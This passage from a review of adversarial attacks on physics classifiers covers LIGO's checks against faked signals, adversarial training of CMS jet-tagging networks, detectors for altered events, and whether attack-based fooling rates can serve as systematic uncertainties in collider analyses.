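Many of the scientists initially assumed the signal was fake because LIGO staff regularly tested the equipment by adding artificial signals, called injections. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016) explain in *Validating gravitational-wave detections* that some earlier injections were "blind", meaning only a small team knew about them. LIGO describes one such test in September 2010, when scientists on duty responded to a planted signal as if it were real, although they knew it might not be. Biwer and colleagues report that the team made no blind injections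 during the upgraded detectors' first run and planned no more.

After the 2015 detection, LIGO included malicious signals in its investigation of the instruments. Evans (2015), in *How we know GW150914 was NOT an injection*, wrote that to replace the stored data, a faker would have had to change redundant copies on several systems at Hanford, Livingston and Caltech, and erase the logs. The faker would also have had to produce more than 30 consistent versions of the signal, because the control system records it at many stages.

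In *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain*, Evans tested directly whether anyone had added a signal to the data. Evans used the outputs of the two light sensors at the start of the digital system to calculate what 30 recordings from later in the chain should contain. All 30 were consistent with the calculation, so nobody had added a signal between those points. When Evans applied the same test to a deliberate injection made after the detection, the recordings clearly differed from the calculation.

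The test could not rule out every method of injection. A separate laser system can push on a detector's mirror, and the resulting signal passes through the digital system just as one from a gravitational wave would. The laser's own monitor would have recorded such an injection, but it showed nothing unusual at the time of GW150914. The monitors would have missed a device hidden in the electronics that drive the mirrors, so staff inspected and photographed the electronics, checked the entry records and sealed the sensitive equipment.

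Evans considered a hidden device the easiest way to fake a signal. This would have required access to both sites, precise timing, a different waveform for each detector and several hours alone with the equipment, and Evans knew nobody who could do it all. The investigation found no evidence of tampering. Evans concluded that a fake would have required a conspiracy among LIGO's most knowledgeable people, but did not rule one out.

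Record-keeping can still fail without malice. Researchers reanalysing LIGO data from June 2007 found an undocumented injection that looked like two merging neutron stars. The signal was so strong that noise would produce one like it less than once in a billion years.

A false collider excess would be harder to trace in one respect, because it could consist of 50 events that each look ordinary, while LIGO's staff could concentrate on a fraction of a second of data. But collider physicists could use a similar method, recalculating each selected event from the raw data and comparing the result at every stage of processing. An insider at ATLAS or CMS would also normally be unable to alter the other experiment's data, so physicists could compare the two.

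## Training and detection methods that reduce fooling

Physicists have borrowed two defences from image recognition. In adversarial training, the classifier learns from altered events. An adversarial detector is a second network that learns to recognise altered events so that analysts can discard them. Both defences sharply reduce how often the kinds of attack used in training succeed. There is less evidence that they help with real simulation errors, and most of it comes from jet-flavour networks at CMS.

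### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights w that give the lowest average loss. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attack:

min over w of the average over events of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of J(w, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets represents the attack, which physicists approximate with FGSM or PGD. At each training step, they alter a batch of events to raise the current network's loss, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on those altered events.

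For small ε, FGSM raises the loss by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), so adversarial training roughly minimises the ordinary loss plus this sum. The sum shrinks only if the gradients shrink, which means the loss becomes nearly flat around each event. In the earlier example with 184 features, the signal event with a score of 0.62 has a loss of 0.47, which ordinary training is meant to lower. The attack raises the loss to 0.93, and adversarial training is meant to lower this value instead.

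Adversarial training can reduce accuracy because it discourages the network from using weak features. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 and averages +0.04 for signal and −0.04 for background. An attack with ε = 0.05 can reverse the sign of either average, so a classifier that uses a weighted sum of features does best to give this one no weight. But 100 independent features like this would together give an AUC of 0.71 without an attack. Adversarial training with ε = 0.05 would discard them all, while training with ε = 0.01 would keep them.

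### A robust jet-flavour network

Stein and colleagues applied adversarial training to the jet-flavour network they had attacked. They altered every training batch with FGSM at ε = 0.01, so the network never trained on an unaltered jet. They then tested the trained network on newly altered jets, with ε up to 0.05.

Adversarial training barely changed performance when there was no attack. The AUC for separating bottom jets from light jets was 0.946 with both ordinary and adversarial training, and for charm and light jets it was 0.759 with ordinary training and 0.757 with adversarial training. Under attack, performance on charm and light jets fell by about 21% for the ordinary network and 8.2% for the adversarially trained one. If these are relative falls in AUC, the ordinary network lost about three-fifths of its advantage over random guessing, and the adversarially trained network lost about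 a quarter.

Late in training, the robust network also became more vulnerable as its accuracy improved, though much less so than the ordinary network. The small ε used in training may help explain why this trade-off between accuracy and robustness was so mild.

Stein and colleagues left stronger attacks to later work. This is a gap in the study because a network can learn to withstand one FGSM step and still be fooled by several smaller ones.

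In a 2023 follow-up to the work of Stein and colleagues, lead author Annika Stein looked directly for the predicted flattening. Stein varied two features of one jet by up to half a standard deviation in either direction, over a grid of 250,000 combinations, and calculated the loss of both networks at each point. The robust network's loss did not change with the jet's angle to the beam, while the ordinary network's loss changed with both features but was generally lower. One jet and two features are a small sample, and Stein had reweighted the training data so that neither feature would help much to identify the flavour.

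Stein also pointed out that testing a network against the attack it trained on favours the defence. The robust network also did better in more neutral tests, which shifted every input up, shifted every input down, or added random noise to all inputs.

### What CMS adopted

Real collisions offer a better test, because they contain whatever errors the simulation actually has. Stein (2022), in *Adversarial training for b-tagging algorithms in CMS*, presented such a test with DeepJet, the CMS network that MiniFool later attacked. The CMS physicists trained one version normally and another on FGSM-altered jets with ε = 0.01. The rules for altering jets were much like those in Stein and colleagues' study, with a cap of 20% on each change instead of 25%. The AUCs in simulation were:

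| Task | Ordinary training, ordinary jets | Ordinary training, altered jets | Adversarial training, ordinary jets | Adversarial training, altered jets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom or light | 0.963 | 0.886 | 0.960 | 0.926 |
| Charm or bottom | 0.897 | 0.722 | 0.884 | 0.817 |
| Charm or light | 0.774 | 0.577 | 0.763 | 0.649 |

Here robustness had a visible price, at most 0.013 in AUC. It also remained incomplete, since the attack still lowered every AUC.

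The physicists then compared scores in simulation with scores in collisions that CMS recorded in 2017, before applying any calibration. They selected three samples of events, each enriched in one jet flavour. For light jets, they used jets produced alongside a Z boson that had decayed into two muons. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of D_JS) between simulated and real scores, in thousandths. The first number in each cell is for ordinary training and the second is for adversarial training.

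| Score | Light-jet sample | Charm-jet sample | Bottom-jet sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom or light | 0.36 → 0.06 | 2.63 → 1.89 | 3.51 → 3.33 |
| Charm or bottom | 0.35 → 0.06 | 2.35 → 3.07 | 2.53 → 3.01 |
| Charm or light | 0.95 → 0.47 | 2.26 → 1.77 | 4.82 → 2.92 |

Agreement with data improved in seven of the nine comparisons, most clearly for light jets. This is the most direct evidence that a defence against artificial attacks also reduces sensitivity to real mismodelling. A network that separates jets less well can also agree better with data because its scores depend less on the inputs, but the losses in AUC were small, so this is unlikely to explain sixfold improvements. The smaller changes are harder to judge without statistical uncertainties.

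One of the two failures, in the charm sample, is less worrying than it looks because Stein found that the robust network recognised charm jets better in real data than in simulation, so analysts would have underestimated its efficiency. Stein suggested that ε = 0.01 was nearly ideal for light jets but too strong for charm jets, and proposed choosing a separate value for each flavour.

A second test on 2017 data used a Particle Transformer, a newer type of network that compares pairs of particles in a jet. *A modern framework for jet tagger development* (2023) reports that adversarial training improved agreement with data "by a large margin" in the sample chosen. An uncertainty wide enough to cover the ordinary network's disagreement with data would also cover most of the adversarially trained network's, but not the other way around.

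CMS has since put the method into regular use. *Novel jet flavour tagging algorithms exploiting adversarial deep learning techniques* (2024), a doctoral thesis, describes the first adversarially robust algorithm in the official reconstruction software of a high-energy particle detector. The algorithm combines a transformer with an attack called the Normed Gradient Method. Stein's follow-up had proposed this kind of attack, which keeps the relative sizes of the gradients instead of only their signs. If three features have gradients of 3, 4 and 0.01, FGSM moves them all by the same amount, while an attack scaled by the gradient's length barely moves the third.

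Sarkar (2024), in *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS*, lists two networks trained on altered inputs for the LHC run that began in 2022. They are RobustParT and its successor, UParT. *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS* (2026) calls UParT the best-performing CMS network for bottom and charm jets. CMS's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) gives the share of simulated bottom jets that each network keeps when it lets through a fixed share of other jets:

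| Network | Adversarial training | 10% let through | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJet | No | 93.6% | 82.8% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| ParticleNet | No | 95.2% | 85.8% | 70.6% | 51.2% |
| RobustParT | Yes | 90.9% | 81.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% |
| UParT, first version | Yes | 95.1% | 85.4% | 71.8% | 56.5% |
| UParT, second version | Yes | 95.5% | 85.9% | 73.4% | 59.6% |

Adversarial training is compatible with top performance. The table doesn't show how much it lowers performance, because the networks also differ in design and training data. For example, the second version of UParT has nearly three times as many parameters as the first and was trained on twice as many jets.

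It is less clear whether simulation and data also agree better for these newer networks. Sarkar compares simulation with 2022–2023 collisions only for ParticleNet, and CMS evaluates UParT only in simulation in its 2025 note. The evidence of better agreement therefore comes from the tests on 2017 data.

De Moor (2024), whose doctoral thesis introduced UParT, argues that robustness is necessary for better performance after calibration. Suppose one network keeps 80% of bottom jets in simulation but 72% in real data, while another keeps 78% in simulation and about 74% in real data. The second network is the better choice, even though it performed worse in simulation.

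### Does a flatter loss carry over to another simulation?

Stein's follow-up cited earlier work suggesting that adversarial methods would do little about errors in the theory of jet formation. In *Enhancing generalization in high-energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks*, Rothen, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested this by training networks on Pythia jets and evaluating them on Herwig jets, and vice versa. The networks had to separate Higgs bosons that decay into two bottom quarks from ordinary jets, using 602 inputs, including 15 features for each of up to 40 particles.

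One study compared four forms of adversarial training. FGSM and PGD alter the events, while sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and its sparse version, SSAM-D, alter the network's weights. SAM shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. SSAM-D shifts only half of the weights and regularly swaps out those whose gradients are smallest for other weights.

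Rothen and colleagues measured the flatness of the loss in two ways. They took repeated small steps that increased the loss and recorded how fast it rose, and they estimated its largest curvature, λ. Moving a distance d in the most curved direction raises the loss by about ½λd², so a smaller λ means a flatter loss. To save computing time, they calculated λ only for the five leading particles or for the network's last layer.

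The table gives λ for Higgs jets in networks trained and tested on Pythia. The last two columns give the background rejection when the network keeps 85% of Higgs jets. Background rejection here is the number of background jets for each one that passes.

| Training method | λ for features | λ for weights | Rejection, Pythia to Herwig | Rejection, Herwig to Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.31 | 11.3 | 15.0 |
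| FGSM | 0.17 | 0.80 | 11.5 | 17.5 |
| PGD | 0.056 | 0.72 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| SAM | 0.82 | 0.11 | 13.8 | 15.6 |
| SSAM-D | 0.98 | 0.22 | 14.2 | 16.3 |
| Ordinary, trained on the test program | – | – | 21.2 | 24.2 |

PGD training recovered about a quarter of the lost rejection in one direction and three-fifths in the other. In a search, that would raise S/√B by about 11% and 17%, compared with 37% and 27% if the network had trained on the right simulation. PGD training thus usefully reduced a kind of error that small input shifts do not directly represent.

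A flatter loss does not fully explain the gains. FGSM made the loss five times flatter with respect to the features but hardly improved rejection in the transfer from Pythia to Herwig. PGD and SAM gave equal results in that direction, although PGD flattened the loss with respect to the features and SAM with respect to the weights. Rothen and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two transfer directions to the networks' dependence on jet mass.

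They chose all the settings using only the training simulation, as analysts would have to do with real data. They gave every method the same 24 hours on the same hardware, so PGD's advantage did not come from extra computing time. But they had no real data, and a network that transfers better between two simulation programs may still reproduce errors common to both.

### Retraining on old attacks

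Bechtle and colleagues used adversarial training against CONSERVAttack. In each of ten rounds on the Higgs data, they altered the training events with different attack settings, added the altered events to all the earlier ones, and trained a new network. The average grey-box fooling ratio fell from about 0.7 to about 0.2. Choosing the best round for each network gave 0.15, but this is probably optimistic if they chose the round using the test events.

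The altered test events came from attacks on the undefended networks, so these ratios do not measure how well a new attack would work against the defended network. Bechtle and colleagues had first tried white-box attacks and say it is very hard to build networks that withstand them.

Flek and colleagues also retrained their three networks in the May 2026 study, using a mixture of ordinary events and events altered within measurement errors. The AUCs changed as follows:

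| Task | Ordinary events, before → after retraining | Altered events, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Top or W pairs | 0.842 → 0.840 | 0.815 → 0.846 |
| Quark or gluon jets | 0.704 → 0.716 | 0.692 → 0.714 |
| Missing transverse energy | 0.668 → 0.660 | 0.658 → 0.666 |

Retraining restored the performance lost to the attack while reducing performance on ordinary events little or not at all. However, the study as described used one set of altered events, made to fool the original network, for both retraining and testing.

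In two of the tasks, the retrained network did slightly better on altered events than on ordinary ones. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they could also come from label leaking. The attack uses each event's true class to choose its shifts, so a network trained on altered events could learn to infer the class from the shifts. Stein and colleagues looked for label leaking in their jet-flavour network and did not find it.

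Even defenders who know the type of attack in advance may not fully withstand it. The network that won the robustness task of the 2025 Bonn competition still lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy on altered events, although some of that loss may be unavoidable because redrawing features destroys information.

### Altered events as extra training data

Training on altered events can also improve accuracy on ordinary events when training data are scarce. Bechtle and colleagues cut the Higgs training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000, trained a network, attacked its training events and added the altered copies. A new network trained on the enlarged set had an AUC about one percentage point higher on ordinary test events, and the improvement appeared in all ten runs.

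The quark–gluon network in the May 2026 study was probably also short of data, and it gained a similar 0.012. Neither study reports whether copies altered by random noise would have worked as well. Physicists can often simulate more events instead, so the method is most useful when detailed simulation takes a lot of computing time.

### Detecting altered events

For the other defence, Bechtle and colleagues trained a second network to separate ordinary events from altered events that had fooled the classifier. They then removed the altered events it recognised and recalculated the fooling ratio. If F is the original ratio and d is the share of successful altered events that the detector catches, the corrected fooling ratio is

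F_corr = F(1 − d)

In the test with a ring of background around the signal, F was 0.354 and d was 0.568, so F(1 − d) was 0.153. On the Higgs data, the detector lowered the grey-box ratio from about 0.7 to between 0.05 and 0.08, which means it caught roughly nine out of ten altered events that had fooled the classifier.

The detector did much better on the Higgs data because an alteration leaves more traces in 30 features than in two. In the ring test, the attack moved background events into the region of the signal, where nothing distinguished them from real signal events. The detector could catch more of them only by rejecting more signal.

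The corrected ratio does not count ordinary events that the detector wrongly rejects, so a detector that rejected every event would have a corrected ratio of zero. In the ring test, the detector wrongly rejected 21% of ordinary events. If a search lost 20% of both signal and background in this way, S/√B would fall by about 11%.

The detector also recognised events from the version of CONSERVAttack that preserves distance correlations. With equally small training samples, it distinguished these events from ordinary ones about as well as it did for the standard attack. Its performance on the standard attack improved with more training events, so the small samples probably explain why the corrected ratios in this test were higher than on the full Higgs data.

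CONSERVAttack's events pass comparisons of histograms and linear correlations, but a simple network can learn to identify most of them. Analysts could look for a similar difference by training a network to separate real events from simulated ones in a control region. This test would be less likely to reveal the much smaller shifts in the May 2026 attack, where a second network did no better than guessing.

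### Do real collisions look like attacked events?

In the test on 2012 CMS collisions, the detectors accepted nearly the same share of real events as of simulated ones, about 80% even when Bechtle and colleagues required a detector score above 0.8. They conclude that real events behaving like adversarial ones probably cannot alone explain the usual loss of performance on real data.

The test can rule out a large share of such events but not a small one. Suppose the detector accepts 80% of ordinary events and 10% of altered ones. If 5% of real events resembled altered ones, the accepted share would fall only from 80% to 76.5%, and variation between detectors might hide that drop. A much smaller share could affect a search that selects one background event in a thousand.

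Across ten detectors, more ordinary simulated events than expected were mislabelled as adversarial two, three or four times. Bechtle and colleagues take this as evidence that a subset of ordinary events shares properties with altered ones. However, their expected numbers assume that every ordinary event is equally likely to be misclassified. Events near a network's decision boundary are harder to classify, so some excess would be likely even without such a subset.

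### An attacker who knows about the detector

An attacker who had the detector's weights could try to fool both networks at once. A gradient attack could maximise

J_classifier + c · J_detector

where J_detector is the detector's loss on an altered event and c sets the importance of evading it. CONSERVAttack could instead discard any candidate change that the detector recognised. Either method would have fewer successful changes to choose from, but there is no reason to assume that none would remain.

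Bechtle and colleagues produced their altered events by attacking the classifier alone, so the corrected ratio of 0.05–0.08 applies to an attacker who ignores the detector. They did not test an attack designed to fool both. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide for machine-learning researchers, recommends testing every defence with attacks designed to defeat it. Such tests matter most for deliberate tampering, but they also matter if physicists want to know the worst change that could escape both the usual checks and the detector.

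### Are there formal guarantees?

A formal guarantee would prove that no allowed change can alter an event's label, which a failed attack does not prove. For a weighted sum of features, the proof is easy. In the 184-feature example, an attack with ε = 0.05 can change the sum by at most 0.92, so no event with a score above 0.72 or below 0.28 can change its label. For a neural network, the proof must follow the whole range of possible inputs through every layer, and an exact answer can take an impractical amount of computing.

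The event-classifier studies described here all measure robustness with attacks, and none provides such a guarantee. The closest case at the LHC concerns the accelerator itself. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that helps operators align crystals that steer stray particles away from the beam. The network uses readings from two radiation monitors, taken while a crystal rotates, to recognise when the crystal is well aligned.

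Fink and colleagues wrote down the property they wanted to prove, including noise shared by both monitors and noise specific to each. But the software rescales every stretch of readings by its own mean and standard deviation, so changing one reading alters all the rescaled values in that stretch. Standard proof tools would need special extensions to handle this step, so the team measured robustness with attacks instead. Further training on altered readings improved accuracy under attack by up to 18.6% without reducing accuracy on ordinary readings.

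Small event classifiers, such as the 12-feature network in the May 2026 study, look like better candidates for a proof of robustness, but the proof would cover only the types and sizes of change specified in it. For example, a guarantee that no 2% shift in the measured momenta can flip an event's label would not cover a simulation that produces the wrong number of particles.

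## Whether a fooling rate can become an error bar

Analysts need an uncertainty for every effect that could change their event counts, including effects they cannot measure with any data. The hardest uncertainties to estimate come from theory. Nobody can calculate from first principles how quarks and gluons turn into the particles that reach the detector, so simulation programs use models with adjustable settings. Pythia models the process as strings breaking, while Herwig models it as clusters decaying.

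Physicists commonly run both Pythia and Herwig and take the difference between their predictions as one standard deviation. If Pythia predicts 100 selected events and Herwig 90, the uncertainty is 10%. Calling this a standard deviation is only a convention, because two programs are not a random sample of possible theories. *Practical Statistics for the LHC* (2015) notes that some theoretical uncertainties have no supporting measurement even in principle, so statistics based on repeated experiments cannot describe them.

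Analysts can also compare simulations one effect at a time. In *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector*, the ATLAS Collaboration did this only for ordinary jets. It compared two versions of Herwig that differ in how quarks and gluons radiate, and two versions of another program, Sherpa, that differ in how particles form. For top-quark jets, it compared Pythia with Herwig, and that comparison combines both effects in one number.

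### Why one difference can miss the error

The difference between two programs may lie along one direction in feature space and the real error along another. For example, suppose a score is the sum of two features. Herwig's average for the first feature is 1 higher than Pythia's, and the programs agree on the second. Real events differ from Pythia's by 0.3 in the first feature and 0.6 in the second. The uncertainty estimated from the difference between the programs is then 1 and the real error is 0.9, so the estimate is large enough. But for a network that uses only the second feature, the estimate is zero and the real error is 0.6.

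Ghosh and Nachman produced this effect in simulation in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (2021). They trained a network on Pythia jets to separate W bosons from ordinary jets, using seven features. They then trained another version against a second network, which was trained to identify from the classifier's score whether a jet came from Pythia or Herwig. (This kind of adversarial training involves no altered events.) At a threshold that keeps 10% of W jets, the difference in background rejection between Pythia and Herwig fell from about 40% to about 20%. The difference between Pythia and Sherpa, which they did not use in training, stayed nearly the same. Analysts with only Pythia and Herwig would have halved their estimated uncertainty, even though the network was still nearly as sensitive to the change from Pythia to Sherpa.

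The same thing happened with an uncertainty that varies continuously. Theorists calculate collisions as a series and stop after a few terms, which makes the result depend on an arbitrary energy scale. Analysts typically halve and double this scale to estimate the effect of the missing terms. Ghosh and Nachman trained one network to separate single top quarks from W bosons produced with jets, then trained a second to be less sensitive to the scale. Changing the scale affected the second network at most half as much as the first, but adding the next term of the series affected it at least about as much. The second network also rejected only about half as much background.

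Ghosh and Nachman advise against training away such uncertainties until physicists know the complete set of independent sources. *Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) describes how to assign parameters to those sources for the truncated series, but models of particle formation would need a similar treatment. Changing the scale can give the wrong uncertainty even for the total rate of a process, which is a much simpler quantity. In *Statistical Patterns of Theory Uncertainties* (2022), Ghosh, Nachman and colleagues found that this method works well for processes governed by the strong force but systematically underestimates the uncertainty for electroweak ones.

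Even a complete list of the sources of uncertainty would not show how their effects combine. *Efficient Estimation of Unfactorizable Systematic Uncertainties* (2025) points out that shifting several independent sources together can change an efficiency in a way that their separate effects do not predict. This is the best argument for using attacks, because they change many features at once.

### Three proposed rules

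Nachman and Shimmin proposed in 2019 that analysts attack their whole procedure, including the definition of the control region and the choice of features to check. If the attack does little harm, the analysts can ignore unknown errors in the relations among features. If it does a lot of harm, the network needs closer scrutiny. The harm is then an upper bound on the effect of realistic errors, possibly one that is far too high. Under this rule, the 25% loss of significance in Nachman and Shimmin's own test is a reason to examine the network, not an error to add to a result.

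Bechtle and colleagues propose that analysts calculate the corrected fooling ratio, which leaves out the altered events that an adversarial detector catches. Analysts would need no extra uncertainty if this ratio lies within the known physical uncertainties and the detector flags similar fractions of real and simulated events. Otherwise, they would look for a missing physical cause and, if they found none, consider adding an uncertainty.

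The May 2026 proposal by Flek and colleagues comes closest to an ordinary error bar. Analysts fix the size of the allowed changes in advance, based on the detector's resolution, and may not adjust it to make the attack more harmful. The uncertainty estimate is the change in signal efficiency or AUC under the attack, provided the histograms and correlations still agree. Flek and colleagues call this estimate conservative and expect it to be small in practice, ideally smaller than the established uncertainties.

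### From an efficiency to a limit

In the test on top-quark and W-boson pairs, the attack lowered the signal efficiency from 0.600 to 0.580, a relative fall of 3.3%. Search results often take the form of a limit on the cross-section, which measures how often collisions produce a particle. If the data allow at most N selected signal events, the limit is

cross-section limit = N / (ε_S · L)

where L is the amount of data. With N = 12 and L = 100 in suitable units, the limit is 0.200 for an efficiency of 0.600 and 0.207 for 0.580, so it weakens by 3.4%. If the production rate halves with every extra 100 GeV of mass, the mass limit falls by about 5 GeV.

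This calculation treats the attack as a known loss of efficiency. An uncertainty that could go in either direction weakens the limit much less, because the effects of higher and lower efficiencies nearly cancel. In a search with no expected background and no observed events, a 3.3% uncertainty on the efficiency weakens the limit by about 0.2%. In their proposal, Flek and colleagues stop at the change in performance and do not specify which treatment to use.

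The change in background could matter more. Both efficiencies apply at the same background rejection, 87.6%, but a search keeps its threshold fixed, so its background count can change. A rough estimate, again assuming normally distributed scores and an attack that moves both classes equally towards each other, is that at a fixed threshold the signal efficiency would fall by about 0.010 and the selected background would rise by about 4%. With 1,000 expected background events, that is roughly 40 more, which exceeds the typical chance fluctuation of 32. The larger shift implied by the fall in AUC would raise the selected background by about 13%.

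For comparison, the total uncertainty in the ATLAS top-squark search was 10% to 23% of the expected background in the 2015–2018 signal regions. Combining independent uncertainties means adding their squares, so an extra 4% would raise a total of 10% to 10.8%, while an extra 13% would raise it to 16.4%. The adversarial uncertainty could therefore be negligible or the largest single item. The comparison is approximate because that search had a different task and thresholds. A tighter threshold would usually increase the relative change in background.

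### Is it really the worst case?

An attack shows that a certain amount of harm is possible, but a better attack might do more. Nachman and Shimmin accept that theirs gives only "a lower bound for the upper bound". They argue that if a network repeatedly proves hard to attack, this supports the current practice of ignoring some uncertainties. That is reasonable, but the strength of the support depends on how hard the attackers tried.

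The same difficulty affects the later proposals. The second attack in the May 2026 study lowered the efficiency to 0.572, which would weaken the limit by 4.9% instead of 3.4%. Bechtle and colleagues say their method estimates an upper bound, but they expect that better settings could produce stronger attacks.

The opposite objection is that the worst change may never occur in nature. Flek and colleagues allow for this by calling their estimate an envelope, but analysts must still give the envelope a statistical meaning before they can use it in a fit. If 3.3% is the largest possible error and every smaller value in either direction is equally likely, the standard deviation is 3.3%/√3, or 1.9%. Treating the full 3.3% as one standard deviation would overstate the uncertainty in that case, but would understate it if the attack had missed the worst change.

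### Labels and event counts

Bechtle and colleagues' rule compares a fraction of labels with a physical uncertainty, which usually applies to an event count. For a single class at a fixed threshold, the fooling ratio limits how much the efficiency can change, but whether that limit is useful depends on the efficiency.

The lower end of the range of corrected fooling ratios on the Higgs data is 0.05. At that ratio, a signal efficiency of 0.60 could change by at most 0.05, or 8% of its value. But if a search selects 100 of 100,000 background events, the same ratio allows 5,000 flips, which could in principle raise the count to 5,100. Even a ratio of 0.0005 could add 50 events, enough for a false discovery if the analysts have assigned no uncertainty to the background. Analysts would do better to measure the net change in selected signal and background at the threshold they use.

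The corrected ratio applies when a search removes the events its detector flags. If analysts use the detector only as a diagnostic and keep all the events, the uncorrected ratio, about 0.7 on the Higgs data, applies instead. Bechtle and colleagues do not compare either ratio with a physical uncertainty for that task, so it is unclear whether their example would pass.

### Counting the same error twice

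Nachman raises a more basic objection to using the detector's resolution as the size of an error. If a detector measures momentum with a random spread of 2% and the simulation reproduces that spread correctly, the spread adds no systematic uncertainty, because the simulated events and the predicted distribution of classifier scores already include it.

The size of an attack should be compared with how wrong the simulated resolution could be. If the real spread is 2.2% and the simulated spread is 2.0%, the simulation is missing a random spread of √(2.2² − 2.0²), or about 0.9%. An attack that allows typical changes of 2% therefore assumes more than twice the missing spread. Analysts usually already assign separate uncertainties to the resolution and the overall energy scale, so adding the result of the attack could count the same error twice.

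Flek and colleagues describe their estimate as complementary to conventional uncertainties, but this does not resolve the overlap between them. The rule of Bechtle and colleagues handles the overlap better because it adds nothing when the known uncertainties are already large enough. Analysts could also subtract the part of the change that the usual variations already explain, but they would need to know how the two effects are related.

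The answer also depends on the chosen error sizes. If the loss of efficiency is proportional to the allowed change, halving the error sizes reduces the loss from 3.3% to about 1.7%, and doubling them raises it to 6.7%. Fixing the sizes in advance stops analysts from adjusting them to get a convenient answer, but the sizes could still be wrong. The May 2026 method also cannot replace the comparison between Pythia and Herwig, because the error sizes describe only the detector.

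The May 2026 study also contains a second estimate, which is the difference in performance on ordinary events between the original network and the one retrained with altered events. The two methods give different answers for signal efficiency:

| Task | Original network | Original network under attack | Retrained network, no attack | Change under attack | Change from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
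| Top or W pairs | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.603 | −3.3% | +0.5% |
| Quark or gluon jets | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.806 | −1.6% | +1.5% |
| Missing transverse energy | 0.490 | 0.480 | 0.480 | −2.0% | −2.0% |

For top-quark and W-boson pairs, retraining changed the efficiency by less than its statistical uncertainty, while the attack changed it by several times as much. In Nachman's terms, the attack measures optimality rather than bias, so it is a poor basis for an error bar.

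### Training with known uncertainties

Analysts can instead design a network to cope with known errors. One way is to give the network an uncertain quantity, such as the jet energy scale, as an extra input. The network then learns the best classification for each possible value, and the final fit uses the data to narrow down the value. *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics* (2021) reports that such networks can give a more sensitive analysis than networks made insensitive to the uncertain quantity.

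The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Development of systematic uncertainty-aware neural network trainings for binned-likelihood analyses*, tried a different method on a measurement of Higgs bosons that decay into two tau leptons. The aim was to measure the signal strength r, the production rate divided by the predicted rate. Ordinary training rewards a network for separating signal from background. The CMS method instead rewards it for reducing the expected uncertainty on r. With one uncertain quantity θ, that uncertainty is approximately

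Δr = 1 / √(F_rr − F_rθ²/F_θθ)

F_rr measures how precisely the histogram of network outputs would determine r if θ were known, and F_θθ does the same for θ if r were known. F_rθ is large when changing θ affects the histogram in much the same way as changing r. The network can therefore reduce Δr by arranging events so that the two changes affect the histogram differently, even if it then separates signal from background slightly less well.

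CMS included 86 sources of uncertainty. In a simplified test with one signal class and one background class, the expected uncertainty on r fell from about 0.61 to 0.46. The statistical part rose from 0.29 to about 0.30, so the whole gain came from the systematic part. In the full version with seven classes, the uncertainties fell by 12% for Higgs bosons produced by gluon fusion and 16% for those produced by the fusion of W or Z bosons. These figures are for expected data in one decay channel, not real collisions.

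This training makes better use of the known uncertainties but does not protect against unknown ones, and it can even make a search more vulnerable to them. CMS describes a case in which the simulation has a flaw that an unrelated variation happens to cover. The training may lead the network to rely on features where that variation is small but the flaw remains. The stated uncertainty then shrinks and no longer covers the error, much as in Ghosh and Nachman's tests.

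No experiment appears to have included an uncertainty derived from adversarial attacks in a published result. IceCube's physicists attacked their tau-neutrino candidates as a check, and CMS trains some of its jet networks on altered inputs, but neither turns a fooling rate into an error bar. In its 2025 study, CMS assumed that a trained network adds no uncertainty of its own and that all questions about the network's uncertainty concern the quality of the model used to describe the data.
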